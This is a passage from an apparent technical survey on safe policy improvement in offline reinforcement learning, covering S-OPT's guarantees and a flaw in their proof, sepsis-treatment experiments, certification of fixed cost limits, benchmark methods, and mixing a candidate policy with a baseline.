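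In the true environment, the difference between the two policies on one objective is exactly a sum over states of the discounted number of times the new policy visits each state, multiplied by the average true advantage of its choices there. The designer knows neither the visit counts nor the true advantages, so the proof replaces the true advantages with the model's and bounds the error. If the model's value for each state-action pair is wrong by at most e(x, a) v_max, the budget keeps the error at each visit below ε v_max. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the slack is ε v_max/(1 − γ). The constraints keep the new policy's advantage in the model at zero or above in every state, so this term cannot lower the total, whichever states the new policy visits most.

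The slack is proportional to the largest possible value, which is a problem for rare harms. With γ = 0.9 and at most one complaint per visit, v_max is 10, so the budget of 0.02 in the video example gives a slack of 2 discounted complaints. This equals 0.2 complaints per visit, seven times the baseline's rate. Reducing the slack to 0.01 per visit would require an ε of 0.001. The service would then need 400 times as many records to make the same changes, or 4 million visits in that state.

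Even so, the guarantee needs less data than the hard rule. In the earlier example with 100 states and a tolerated loss of 10 percent, ε has to be 0.005. Suppose there are two objectives and the error term is for values instead of transitions, which removes the factor 2^|X|. Moving all probability from one action to another then takes about 3.1 million visits to each, while the hard rule required at least 21 million, even with its improved bound. The soft rule also allows small changes earlier. After 10,000 visits to each action, the policy could move about 6 percentage points of probability between them.

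Adding objectives widens the error terms only slightly. All objectives share the same transition probabilities, so each new one requires estimating only its own average rewards. Satija and colleagues calculate that, with d objectives, the total failure probability grows by a factor of 1 + d/2^|X|, or 0.2 percent for two objectives and ten states. If the designer instead bounds the error in the values, the number of objectives multiplies the quantity inside the logarithm. In the 100-state example, the error terms are then 4 percent wider with two objectives than with one, and 12 percent wider with ten. But each objective also adds a constraint in every state, and in experiments with more than 17 objectives the method mostly stayed with the baseline.

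### A flaw in the proof and a partial repair

The guarantee depends on faulty theorems about the soft variant. Scholl and colleagues first reported the problems in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (January 2022), after the multi-objective method had appeared. They expanded the argument later that year in the paper whose experiments the previous section described. They found two errors, and the advantage constraints of S-OPT repair only one.

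The repaired error concerns policies that have gone through several improvement steps. Such a policy may not have a positive advantage in every state, so Nadjahi and colleagues used a different theorem. That theorem assumes that uncertainty grows slowly enough that the average error term at the next state-action pair is at most κ times the current one, for some κ below 1/γ.

Scholl and colleagues disprove this with a simple example. One state has a single action, which leads with equal probability to one of n final states. If the logs contain N visits to the first state, each final state has N/n visits on average. Error terms shrink with the square root of the visit count, so the average error term at the next step is at least √n times as large as the first. For any discount factor above 0.71, two final states are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues also tested the random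 problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, and no baseline and dataset that they tried satisfied the assumption for any discount factor above 0.6.

S-OPT does not need this assumption. Its constraints always measure advantage relative to the original baseline, so the final policy satisfies them no matter how many improvement steps came before. The guarantee therefore has the same form as the simpler theorem, whose proof it follows.

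In checking this theorem's conditions, Satija and colleagues mistakenly treat the advantage condition as equivalent to a weaker one, that the new policy's overall return in the model is no lower than the baseline's. The weaker condition is not enough. Suppose a policy lowers complaints by 0.03 per visit in one state and raises them by 0.01 in a second. If the model divides visits equally between the two states, complaints fall by 0.01 on average and the policy meets the weaker condition. But if 90 percent of visits actually go to the second state, complaints rise by 0.006. The mistake is harmless because S-OPT imposes the advantage condition in every state, which rules out this policy.

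The remaining error is in the simpler theorem itself. Its proof requires a bound on the difference between the model's value for each state-action pair and the true value, which Nadjahi and colleagues derive from Hoeffding's inequality. But that inequality applies to averages of independent quantities, and a value computed from an estimated model is not such an average, because it combines counts from many pairs, including those the policy reaches only later. Scholl and colleagues know of no way to apply the inequality to such a value. The proof therefore does not establish the bound, though they do not show that the bound is false.

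The appendix of Satija and colleagues bounds only the one-step errors in transition probabilities and average rewards, so it does not close this gap. A value accumulates these errors over all later steps, and a state-action pair with many records can lead to pairs with few. Nadjahi and colleagues used the disproved assumption to control this accumulation.

Scholl and colleagues repair the theorem by estimating the baseline's values without a model. For each state-action pair, they average the returns that the logs show after each visit to it. Hoeffding's inequality covers this average if the returns are independent. The corrected guarantee has the same form, with two changes:

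- The advantage constraint has to use these averages of logged returns instead of the model's values.
- The slack depends on the largest return that any single series of decisions can produce, which can be greater than v_max, the largest expected return.

S-OPT computes its advantages in the model, so the corrected theorem does not cover the published version. With large datasets the two estimates will usually agree closely, but a policy's advantage can be slightly positive by one and negative by the other. The stated guarantee for S-OPT is therefore plausible but unproven.

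A designer could obtain a proof by replacing the model's advantages with averages of logged returns, computed for each objective. The problem in each state would still be a linear program, and the baseline would still satisfy its constraints. The error terms would have to include the number of objectives, which has the small effect calculated above. The independence condition is harder to meet, because returns from overlapping parts of one series are not independent. Using only the first visit to each pair in each series would solve this but discard some data. Logged returns also include all the randomness from later in the series, so the advantages would often be noisier than those from a model.

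Another option is to combine the advantage constraints with the hard rule, which Scholl and colleagues still consider provably safe but which needs much more data. Neither option is obvious from the method's own literature. Simão and colleagues had relied on the soft variant's bound when they extended it to estimated baselines, and Microsoft's overview still presents its guarantees without mentioning the flaw.

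### Results on random grids

Without a proof, the case for S-OPT depends more on experiments. Satija and colleagues first tested it on grids of 10 by 10 cells, where they could compute every policy's true returns. An agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching the opposite corner. It loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach that corner and, on a separate objective, 1 point for each step in a pit. About 30 percent of the cells are pits. Moves can fail, with a probability that varies between cells and actions.

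On each of the 100 grids, they tested twelve combinations of weights and baseline quality, with baselines that ranged from 10 to 90 percent optimal policy. The logs held 10 to 2,000 series of at most 200 steps, and δ was 0.1. They used the fixed limit of two steps in pits only to define the optimal policy from which they built the baselines. A policy again counted as a failure if it took longer to reach the goal or spent more time in pits than the baseline did.

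| Method | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Maximize the weighted sum | High at every dataset size |
| Add the advantage constraints | High on small datasets, falling as data increase |
| Add the budget as well (S-OPT) | Below 0.1 at every dataset size |

The comparison separates the effects of the two constraints. More data do not help a learner that ignores the individual objectives, because it can still increase the weighted sum by making one of them worse. The advantage constraints are meant to prevent this, but they rely on the model, which is inaccurate when data are scarce. The budget protects against the model's errors. As expected, failures became more common when ε rose from 0.1 to 1.

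Satija and colleagues also tuned ε for each combination on a single grid before running the method on all 100. They discarded the values that led to a failure on that grid and kept the remaining value with the largest improvement. With the tuned ε, S-OPT improved on the baseline more than the importance-sampling method did with the same amount of data, while keeping its failure rate below 0.1.

The theorem does not account for these low failure rates. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per step in a pit, v_max can be as high as 100. Even the smallest fixed budget, ε = 0.01, then gives a slack of 0.01 × 100 × 100 = 100. An agent that spent all 200 steps in pits would have a discounted cost of only 87, so the guarantee excludes nothing. The experiment counted any loss as a failure, which is a much stricter standard. The results show that the method was reliable on average across these grids, but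 a certificate would have to hold for a new environment without such a test.

Satija and colleagues also compared S-OPT with a method that Le, Voloshin and Yue published in 2019 for learning from logs under constraints. It is a Lagrangian method, which gives each constraint a penalty weight and adjusts the weights over many rounds until the learned policy appears to satisfy them all. It failed often, especially on small datasets, where none of the settings Satija and colleagues tried kept the failure rate low, even when the weights had stopped changing.

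The guarantee of Le and colleagues assumes good coverage, which small logs do not provide. Their method also makes no allowance for errors in its estimates, so its Lagrange multipliers can lead it to a policy that only seems to meet the constraints. The result supports making such an allowance. It is weaker evidence on whether fixed or baseline-relative constraints are easier to satisfy, because Satija and colleagues judged both methods by the baseline's returns, while constrained learning of this kind usually starts from limits the user supplies.

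### Treatment of sepsis

The second experiment uses hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses for a given patient are uncertain. Satija and colleagues took the records of 20,954 intensive care patients from a public database and divided each patient's record into four-hour steps. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the treatments into 25 combinations of doses.

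The main objective is survival, with a reward of 100 if the patient lives and −100 if not. The second objective is a cost of 10 each time the policy chooses a treatment that appears fewer than ten times in the training data for that state. This cost measures how unfamiliar a treatment is, not whether it harms patients. Satija and colleagues included it because policies previously learned from these records had recommended implausibly aggressive treatment. The baseline is the clinicians' behavior.

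Nobody could test the learned policies on patients, so the results are estimates from held-out records, averaged over ten random splits of the data. The estimates come from a doubly robust estimator, which combines importance weights with a model.

| Weights (survival, rare treatments) | Method | Survival return | Rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| 1, 0 | Weighted sum only | 97.68 | 27.64 |
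| 1, 0 | With advantage constraints | 91.62 | 15.18 |
| 1, 0 | S-OPT | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| 1, 1 | Weighted sum only | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| 1, 1 | S-OPT | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| 0, 0 | Weighted sum only | −89.39 | 22.99 |
| 0, 0 | S-OPT | 67.73 | 13.24 |

When only survival has a weight, the unconstrained policy has by far the highest estimated survival return but doubles the cost of rare treatments. S-OPT improves slightly on the clinicians in both respects. The importance-sampling method has a survival return of 65.95, exactly the clinicians' score on one test set, so it probably just returned the baseline. Setting the weights to zero is an extreme case of a badly specified objective, because the learner has nothing to optimize. The unconstrained policy then performs disastrously, while S-OPT stays close to the clinicians. With equal weights, every method satisfies both constraints.

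The highest survival estimates are hard to believe. Survivors spent 57 hours in intensive care on average, or about 14 steps. With γ = 0.99, discounting over 14 steps reduces a reward of 100 to about 87, so a policy that saved every patient in the usual time would score about 87. The unconstrained policy could score its estimated 97.68 only if patients also recovered much faster, so estimation error is a likelier explanation. The estimate of 86.77 for S-OPT with equal weights is also suspect, because it is close to the score for saving every patient. Satija and colleagues warn against considering these policies ready for use in hospitals.

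The policies also have no certificate. Satija and colleagues set δ to 1, which allows the guarantee to fail every time, and tuned ε on validation data. The next table shows how S-OPT's estimated results depend on ε when only survival has a weight. The last column uses a weighted version of the same estimator.

| ε | Survival return | Rare-treatment cost | Same cost, weighted estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
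| 0 (the clinicians) | 64.78 | 13.58 | 13.58 |
| 0.01 | 66.11 | 13.42 | 13.46 |
| 0.1 | 73.70 | 12.30 | 13.80 |
| 0.5 | 78.19 | 16.21 | 13.10 |
| 1 | 84.03 | 15.54 | 12.17 |
| No limit | 91.62 | 15.18 | 13.56 |

The reported policy uses ε = 0.01. When ε is 0.1 or higher, the two estimators often disagree about whether the policy breaks the constraint on rare treatments. The advantage constraints applied in every row, so a cost above 13.58 means either the model or the estimator is wrong. With equal weights, the tuned ε was so large that the budget had no effect, and S-OPT gave the same result as the advantage constraints alone.

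A smaller δ would not have made these policies certifiable. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, setting it to 0.05 would widen the error terms by at most about 13 percent, so the same policy would fit a budget of 0.0113. Even if the theorem held, the slack for survival would then be 0.0113 × 100/0.01, or 113 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The designer could conclude only that the survival return is above about −48, which could be true even if most patients died. Tuning ε does not by itself invalidate such a guarantee, because the same error terms apply to every ε, but the slack is then whatever the tuning produces.

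The experiment does show that S-OPT recommends treatments that clinicians choose more often. In 722 of the 750 states, the clinicians' most common choice is to give no vasopressors. The policy that maximizes survival alone recommends vasopressors in 562 of those states, including a large dose in 295. S-OPT with equal weights recommends them in 93, including a large dose in 47. On average, clinicians chose the unconstrained policy's recommended treatment 3 percent of the time in the same state, compared with 25 percent for S-OPT's.

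Deleting rare treatments from the data would also prevent a learner from choosing them, but the result depends heavily on the cutoff for "rare". When Satija and colleagues deleted every treatment with fewer than 100 records in a state, the unconstrained learner's survival return fell to 11.26, compared with the clinicians' 65.95 on the same test set. Their method reached an estimated 86.75 when they kept those records and assigned a cost to the rare treatments instead.

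## Certifying a fixed cost limit from the baseline's logs

Baseline bootstrapping bounds how far a candidate's cost can rise above the baseline's. To meet a fixed limit d, a designer can add this bound to an upper bound on the baseline's cost and check that the sum is at most d, as in the earlier video example with a slack of 0.019.

Let U_b be an upper bound on the baseline's cost that fails with probability at most δ₁, and let U_Δ be an upper bound on the increase that fails with probability at most δ₂. If neither bound fails, the candidate's cost is at most U_b + U_Δ. The designer can therefore certify the limit, with a failure probability of at most δ₁ + δ₂, whenever

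U_b + U_Δ ≤ d.

Satija and colleagues sketch this conversion for returns in a short remark. In terms of cost, their U_Δ is the model's estimate of the cost increase plus an error term for limited data, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the baseline's cost. If U_Δ plus the baseline bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found". As written, the remark applies Hoeffding's inequality to the gap between the baseline's true value and its value in the model, which raises the independence problem that Scholl and colleagues found in the soft variant's proof. A designer can avoid this problem by averaging the costs in the logs.

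Any weakness in the relative bound also carries over to the fixed limit. In the S-OPT video example, the slack alone was 0.2 complaints per visit, so the conversion could not certify any limit below 0.2, however good the baseline was.

Certifying a fixed limit requires everything a relative certificate does, plus a measurement of the baseline's own cost. A plain average of the logged costs is enough, however many decisions each series contains, but it can still be noisy.

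### What the added measurement costs

In the 10,000-case example, both policies cause harm in 5 percent of cases and differ in a tenth of them. The variance of the candidate's cost level is the sum of 0.0475 from the baseline's own cost and 0.005 from the difference between the two policies' costs. (The two add up exactly because the policies have equal costs, which makes the errors uncorrelated.) About nine tenths of the variance therefore comes from the baseline, which the organisation already runs.

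The table shows how far below the limit the candidate's estimated cost must be for a certificate at δ = 0.05. The last row covers only part of the task.

| Bound | Margin |
|---|---|
| One bound on the candidate's cost level | 0.0038 |
| Separate bounds on the baseline's cost and on the increase, each at δ/2 | 0.0057 |
| Hoeffding bound on the baseline's cost alone, at the full δ | 0.012 |

Separate bounds are looser than necessary because they add two unfavorable errors that are unlikely to be large at once. Dividing δ unevenly helps little, since the best split lowers the margin only from 0.0057 to about 0.0055. For a limit of 5.5 percent, the separate bounds require 12,800 cases and the single bound requires 5,700.

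When the logs are the only data and each case is a single decision, the designer should therefore bound the cost level directly. The importance-sampling test of Satija and colleagues does this if the fixed limit d replaces the baseline's observed average. This replacement also closes the gap in their proof, because d is known and has no sampling error.

The conversion is more useful when the relative bound is much tighter than any available direct bound on the candidate's cost. In the earlier video site example, the compatible models put the candidate's cost in the new, poorly logged section between 0.030 and 0.090, but it was 0.010 below the baseline's in all of them. Suppose a count of all complaints on the site shows that the baseline's cost is at most 0.055. The candidate's cost is then at most 0.045, which meets the limit of 0.060 without more detailed records from that section.

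### Long records of the baseline

Organisations often have much longer records of harm than of decisions. The video service may have logged action probabilities for only a month but counted complaints for years. The count contains no information about the candidate, but it does measure C_b. The designer can add the paired difference from the logs to the average from this monitoring record. If the record has M cases and is independent of the 10,000 logged ones, the variance of the sum is

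0.0475/M + 0.005/10,000.

| Monitoring record | Margin with separate bounds | Margin with one bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0057 | 0.0038 |
| 100,000 cases | 0.0027 | 0.0016 |
| 1 million cases | 0.0018 | 0.0012 |

If the designer knew the baseline's cost exactly, the margin would still be 0.0012, so a record of a million cases removes almost all of the added task. For a limit of 5.2 percent, the record reduces the number of detailed logs needed from 35,500 to about 3,500.

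The record can also change the result for the candidate in the video example. With only the 1,000 logged visits, the separate bounds are 0.040 on the baseline's cost and 0.023 on the increase. Their sum, 0.063, exceeds the limit of 0.060. If a million earlier visits had the same complaint rate, the bound on the baseline's cost would fall to 0.028 and the sum to 0.051, so the candidate would pass.

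All this assumes that the record reflects the baseline's current performance. Suppose harm occurred in 4.6 percent of cases during most of the record but occurs in 5 percent today. The record would understate the baseline's cost by nearly 0.004, more than three times the margin of 0.0012. Confidence intervals don't account for this error. A shorter, more recent record is safer, and 100,000 cases are enough to give most of the benefit.

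### How headroom changes the task

With ample headroom, a fixed limit is easier to certify than a baseline-relative one. Under the t-test, the candidate in the video example passes for the limit of 0.060 but not for a slack of 0.01. Ample headroom can also make strict bounds practical. In the 10,000-case example, certifying a rise of at most 0.002 with Hoeffding's inequality takes 1.5 million cases, but certifying a limit of 10 percent takes only about 2,400.

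When headroom is close to zero, even the baseline may fail the test. Suppose the limit is 5.2 percent and the designer tests the baseline, whose true cost is 5 percent, on 10,000 cases. The upper bound is 0.36 percentage points above the observed cost, so the baseline passes only if its observed cost is 4.84 percent or less, which happens in about 23 percent of datasets. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 73,000 cases, which a monitoring record could supply.

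If the limit equals the baseline's true cost, the baseline passes at most 5 percent of the time, however much data there is. A relative constraint avoids this problem because the baseline's estimated difference from itself is zero in every dataset.

When headroom is negative, the designer has to show that the candidate reduces cost by at least a set amount. Suppose the limit is 4.9 percent and, in the contested tenth of cases, the first action causes harm 2 percent of the time and the second 8 percent. The baseline chooses evenly between them, so its overall cost is still 5 percent. A candidate that always takes the first action has an overall cost of 4.7 percent. Bounding the candidate's cost directly takes about 31,700 cases. If a long record has already established the baseline's cost, about 3,400 are enough.

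These numbers hold only if the baseline often took the safer action. Suppose it did so only once in a hundred contested cases, and the other action causes harm 5.03 percent of the time, which keeps the baseline's cost at 5 percent. The candidate's cost is still 4.7 percent, but certifying it now requires about 136,000 cases even when the baseline's cost is known. The baseline would have taken the safer action in only about 136 of those cases, and about three of them would have ended in harm, so the normal approximation behind the calculation is doubtful. If the baseline never took the safer action, reweighting could not certify the candidate.

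Baseline bootstrapping has the same limitation, because it copies the baseline wherever records are scarce. It can certify a limit below the baseline's cost only if its estimated cost reduction exceeds the gap between that cost and the limit, plus the error term. A baseline that breaks the limit in nearly every logged decision provides few examples of how to meet it.

### What "no solution found" leaves open

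A fixed limit may be impossible to meet, and a test cannot distinguish this from a shortage of data. In the last example, suppose the logs cover every available action and no policy can do better than 4.7 percent. The test will usually return "no solution found" both for an impossible limit of 4.6 percent and for an achievable limit of 4.9 percent with only 1,000 cases.

If even a lower confidence bound on a candidate's cost is above the limit, more data are unlikely to show that the candidate meets it. But showing that no policy can meet the limit would require a lower bound on the cost of every policy, including those that take actions missing from the logs. An action that the baseline never tried might be harmless, and no amount of logged data can rule this out.

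*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) studies a narrower problem in which the two explanations can be separated. Its method selects logged episodes (complete runs of a task) for training. It ranks all episodes by a learned safety score and considers up to twelve cutoffs. It then uses 200 episodes labeled as over or under the cost limit to test whether at most a quarter of the selected episodes are over the limit.

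They prove that if every cutoff selects too many over-limit episodes, the chance of a certificate is at most δ, however many labels the designer collects. If the strictest cutoff selects few enough, the chance approaches 1 as the labels come to cover the whole dataset. The table shows how many labels were needed for a 50% chance of a certificate on some of their simulated tasks. The margin is a quarter minus the lowest over-limit share at any cutoff.

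| Margin | Labels for an even chance of a certificate |
|---|---|
| 0.209 | 64 |
| 0.110 | 203 |
| 0.037 | 1,064 |
| 0.014 | More than 3,200 |
| Zero or less (six tasks) | Never |

With 200 labels, the task with a margin of 0.037 received a certificate only about 16 percent of the time. A refusal on that task would look the same as a refusal on a task where certification is impossible. Haroon and Fleming could distinguish the two cases because their benchmark has a label for every episode.

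When a requirement is impossible to meet, δ limits how often the procedure issues a certificate, but every certificate it issues is false. On one of their tasks, which had no acceptable cutoff, the procedure issued a false certificate in about 5 percent of trials, within its δ of 0.1. Likewise, if no policy can meet the cost limit, a valid procedure will rarely return a policy, but any policy it does return will break the limit.

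### Fixed limits in current benchmarks

Recent research on offline safe reinforcement learning focuses on meeting fixed limits in simulated control and driving tasks. Methods usually combine the limit on expected cost with a rule that keeps the new policy close to the logged behavior, as *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* does. The rule is often a penalty for departing from logged actions. It resembles the budget in soft bootstrapping, but it is meant to keep the policy where the learned estimates are accurate and does not bound the policy's cost relative to the baseline's.

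The limits are test settings. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the DSRL collection of tasks, recommends training each method at several limits to see how well it adapts. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the standard values as 10, 20 and 40 units of cost per episode for two groups of tasks, and 20, 40 and 80 for a third. Papers usually report cost as a multiple of the limit, so a value of 1 or less counts as safe. The standard score averages this ratio over the three limits, which can hide a violation at the tightest one.

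On these tasks, headroom is usually negative when the limit is tight. The 2026 paper on latent feasibility used limits of 5 and 10, and a policy trained to imitate all the logged data exceeded them on all 26 tasks, with costs about 1.5 to 19 times the limit. Guaranteeing that a new policy costs no more than this imitation policy would not ensure that it meets the limit.

The limits are still achievable because the benchmark's data come from expert policies trained under many different cost limits. The dataset merges their episodes and thins out those with similar reward and cost, so it contains both low-cost and high-cost behavior. An organisation whose logs come from a single high-cost baseline may have much less to learn from. Researchers can simulate this situation with the benchmark's filter, which removes episodes within a chosen range of cost and reward.

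### Methods and what they prove

The main methods differ in how they keep cost under the limit.

- **FOCAL**, the method in the 2026 paper on latent feasibility, estimates from which states a policy can still avoid all violations. It trains the policy to raise reward in those states and to reduce violations elsewhere. When the policy runs, it generates several possible actions and discards those with a high estimated hazard.
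- **O3SRL** comes from Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It is a Lagrangian method like that of Le and colleagues, but it chooses among a few fixed penalty weights, which avoids having to estimate each intermediate policy's cost from the logs.
- **PDOCRL**, by Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, also adjusts penalties. It reweights the logged states and actions to match how often the new policy would visit them.
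- **CAPS**, from *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trains several policies with different balances of reward and cost. At each step, it considers the actions they propose and keeps those for which the cost so far plus the expected future cost is within the limit. It then takes the one with the highest expected reward, so the limit can change after training.

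| Method | Limits | Tasks within the limit | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 5 or 10 | 26 of 26 | Effects of estimation error on training |
| O3SRL | 5 | 8 of 8 | Approximate solution of the penalized problem |
| PDOCRL | Average over three limits | 8 of 8 | Constraints hold up to an error term, under assumptions |
| CAPS | Average over several limits | 34 of 38 | Safety if the cost estimates are exact |

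None of the four comes with a certificate computed from the logs. The theorem for PDOCRL is the closest, since it holds for a finite dataset with probability at least 1 − δ, but it allows each constraint to be violated by up to an error term that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. The error also depends on how well the logs cover the optimal policy, and the designer must supply a bound on that coverage. Ko and colleagues also assume that some policy satisfies every constraint by a margin, and that the learner's function classes can represent the relevant values. A designer cannot verify these conditions from the logs.

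O3SRL's theorem covers an average over all the policies produced during training, while the experiments use only the last policy. The theorem also includes the unknown error of the underlying learning algorithm. FOCAL's results are described in its paper as "empirical safety".

Other papers use stronger words for the same kind of evidence. In *Divide and Conquer*, Zhu, Ying and Wei switch from maximizing reward to minimizing cost in states they estimate to be unsafe. They write that experiments show "strict safety guarantees", but experiments cannot provide a guarantee in the Seldonian sense.

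Two more recent methods handle the limit differently. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) keeps a limit on expected cost and removes unsafe actions during training by tracking a budget that changes over time. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the limit at exactly zero.

The lack of certificates has practical causes. Importance weights are impractical because episodes in these tasks can run to hundreds of steps and the action probabilities behind the merged logs are unknown. Bounds based on counts do not apply because states are continuous. The CAPS paper adds that current methods for evaluating a policy from logs are not reliable enough to ensure safety. CAPS and O3SRL perform well partly because they avoid such evaluation, but a certificate from logs requires it.

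### How much measured compliance is worth

Chemingui and colleagues tested O3SRL against eight other methods at the tight limit of 5, and only O3SRL stayed within the limit on all eight tasks. Two of the other methods did so on six tasks, and imitating only the logged episodes that met the limit did so on one. On one task, O3SRL's normalized reward rose from 0.62 at a limit of 5 to 0.69 at 20 and 0.76 at 40, and it stayed within the limit each time.

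Each of these results is an average over three training runs with 20 test episodes each, and an average below the limit can include a policy that exceeds it. On a simulated drone task, O3SRL's average cost was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across the runs. Since costs cannot be negative, this is possible only if one run had a cost of about twice the limit and the other two had almost none. FOCAL's average of 0.65 on a navigation task has a standard deviation of 1.10, which also implies one run at nearly twice the limit. A designer who trained only one policy could have ended up with either of the policies that exceeded the limit.

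Results for the same method also vary between papers. Chemingui and colleagues and the FOCAL paper both tested FISOR, an earlier method that aims for zero violations. On the same drone task, with the same limit of 5, Chemingui and colleagues measured a cost of 2.52 times the limit, while the FOCAL paper reported 0.55 times the limit. On a second task, the costs were 1.28 and 0, respectively.

Twenty episodes that all stay within the limit are weak evidence that the expected cost does too. The true share of episodes that exceed the limit could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If such an episode can cost 100, the expected cost could be 14, almost three times the limit of 5.

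A policy with low cost may also perform the task poorly. PDOCRL's average cost over the eight tasks was 0.30 times the limit, but its normalized reward was close to zero on two of them and −0.26 on a third, which is below the lowest reward on record for that task.

A designer cannot always create a safety margin by setting the learner's target cost below the limit. Haroon and Fleming tried this with the Constrained Decision Transformer, which takes a target cost as an input. On eight navigation tasks with a limit of 25, its policies exceeded the limit at every target, the lowest of which was 5. On one of these tasks, the target of 5 produced a cost of about 100.

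### A certificate for the data and a test of the policy

Haroon and Fleming's own method provides a finite-sample certificate for a fixed limit, but it applies to the training data. The procedure has a probability of at most 0.1 of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the episodes exceed the limit. It then trains a policy to imitate the selected episodes. If no selection passes, the procedure trains on a cautious selection and reports it as uncertified.

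The resulting policies met the limit on twelve of the fifteen tasks, although the procedure had certified the data for only four. Part of the gap arises because the certificate counts any episode over the limit as unsafe, even one that costs 26 against a limit of 25. A policy can imitate many such episodes and still have an acceptable average cost.

Conversely, a policy trained on mostly safe episodes can be unsafe, because imitation is imperfect and its errors can lead to states that the episodes do not cover. On a swimming task, only 14.5 percent of the selected episodes were over the cost limit of 20, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 58.9.

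Haroon and Fleming also tried to certify the average cost of the selected episodes, which is closer to the usual constraint. This version issued a certificate on only one task, in 5 to 8 percent of trials.

To certify the policies themselves, the researchers ran them and computed an upper bound on expected cost from the new episodes. On ten of the fifteen tasks, the bound was below the limit in every training run, compared with twelve tasks for the measured average. Running the policies carries little risk in a simulator, but outside one it exposes people to a policy before anyone has certified it.

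## The baseline as a fallback: what it gives and what it costs

When a designer cannot certify a candidate policy, the organisation can fall back on the baseline, which is the policy it was using before. It can use the baseline for every decision, only in states where records are scarce, or for a random share of decisions.

The simplest fallback is to go back to the baseline entirely. In the importance-sampling method of Satija and colleagues, the baseline stays in use if no candidate passes the test. The organisation then incurs exactly the baseline's cost, but it loses everything the candidates offered, even if one only just failed.

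Baseline bootstrapping falls back one state at a time. It copies the baseline in states where the logs contain too few records and improves on it elsewhere. This keeps more of the possible gain, but the new policy can have a higher cost than the baseline. For example, if it sends more visitors to a section of the site that draws many complaints, complaints can rise even though it copies the baseline's choices inside that section. The new policy therefore still needs a certificate.

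A mixture randomly uses either the candidate or the baseline, with the choice made once per episode or at every decision.

### Mixing by episode

Suppose the video service assigns each visitor to the candidate with probability α and to the baseline otherwise, and keeps that assignment for the visitor's whole series of visits. The mixture's expected cost is then a weighted average of the two policies' costs:

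C(mixture) = α C(π) + (1 − α) C_b.

Let U_c be an upper bound on the candidate's cost and U_b an upper bound on the baseline's, each with a failure probability of δ/2. Both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and the mixture then costs at most αU_c + (1 − α)U_b. Requiring this to be no more than the fixed limit d gives the largest share of visitors that the candidate can safely receive:

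α = (d − U_b) / (U_c − U_b).

The formula applies when U_b is below the limit and U_c is above it. For d = 0.06, U_b = 0.054 and U_c = 0.08, the share is 0.006/0.026, or about 23 percent. The same two bounds cover every α, so the designer can calculate the share from the data without using more of δ.

When headroom is small, a better bound on the baseline helps more than a better bound on the candidate. Lowering U_b by 0.003 raises the share to 31 percent, while lowering U_c by the same amount raises it only to 26 percent. The baseline's bound is also easier to improve, because a long record of complaints is enough.

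For a baseline-relative constraint, the designer needs only an upper bound U_Δ on the candidate's increase in cost. The mixture raises cost by at most αU_Δ, so the candidate's largest allowed share is ζ/U_Δ. In the earlier example with 1,000 visits, the bound on the increase was 0.021, so the candidate failed with a slack of 0.01. The service could still use the candidate for a little under half of its visitors.

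The mixture also produces direct evidence about the candidate. If 23 percent of 10,000 visitors receive the candidate, the service observes about 2,300 people under it without reweighting. But the limit holds only on average over all visitors. Those assigned to the candidate may face a cost of up to 0.08, so this kind of mixing is unsuitable where a law or professional duty protects each person separately.

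### Mixing by action

Thomas and colleagues mix the policies at every decision. In state x, their mixed policy takes action a with probability

απ(a | x) + (1 − α)π_b(a | x).

With α = 0.5, for example, an action that the baseline takes with probability 0.4 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever probability the candidate gives it. Thomas and colleagues use α to stop the search from overfitting a small dataset, and choose its value by cross-validation.

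For a single decision, mixing by action is the same as mixing by episode. Over several decisions, it can produce sequences that neither policy would produce alone, so the cost is no longer a weighted average of the two policies' costs. Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but cause a reaction in any patient who receives both. The baseline always gives the first drug and the candidate always gives the second, so both policies have a cost of zero. An equal mixture by episode also has a cost of zero. An equal mixture by action gives both drugs to half of all patients within two doses, and to 99.8 percent within ten.

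The error can also go the other way. If harm occurs only after ten consecutive doses of the second drug, mixing by episode harms half of all patients, while mixing by action harms about one in a thousand. The formula for the largest safe share therefore does not apply to mixing by action. The designer has to test the mixed policy itself, as Thomas et al. and Satija et al. do.

Mixing by action keeps importance weights small, which is its one statistical advantage. In the first section, ten new videos in a row had a weight of about 9,500. With α = 0.1, the weight of each new video falls from 2.5 to 1.15, and ten in a row have a weight of about 4. Mixing by episode with the same α would leave a weight of about 950.

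Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit these weights directly. Starting from a safe policy π₀ and an optimized policy π, they give each action a probability proportional to

min( π(a | x), β π₀(a | x) ).

The adjusted policy matches the safe baseline when β is small and the optimized candidate when β is large. In the video example, it equals the baseline at β = 0.625 and the candidate at β = 2.5. At β = 1, it shows new videos 29 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the baseline and 50 percent for the candidate.

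The algorithm starts near the safe policy and raises β until the estimated risk, with an allowance for limited data, exceeds the user's limit. Risk may not rise steadily between the two policies, so a higher β could look acceptable again, but the algorithm does not search further. A search from the other end could stop at an aggressive policy whose risk looks low only by chance.

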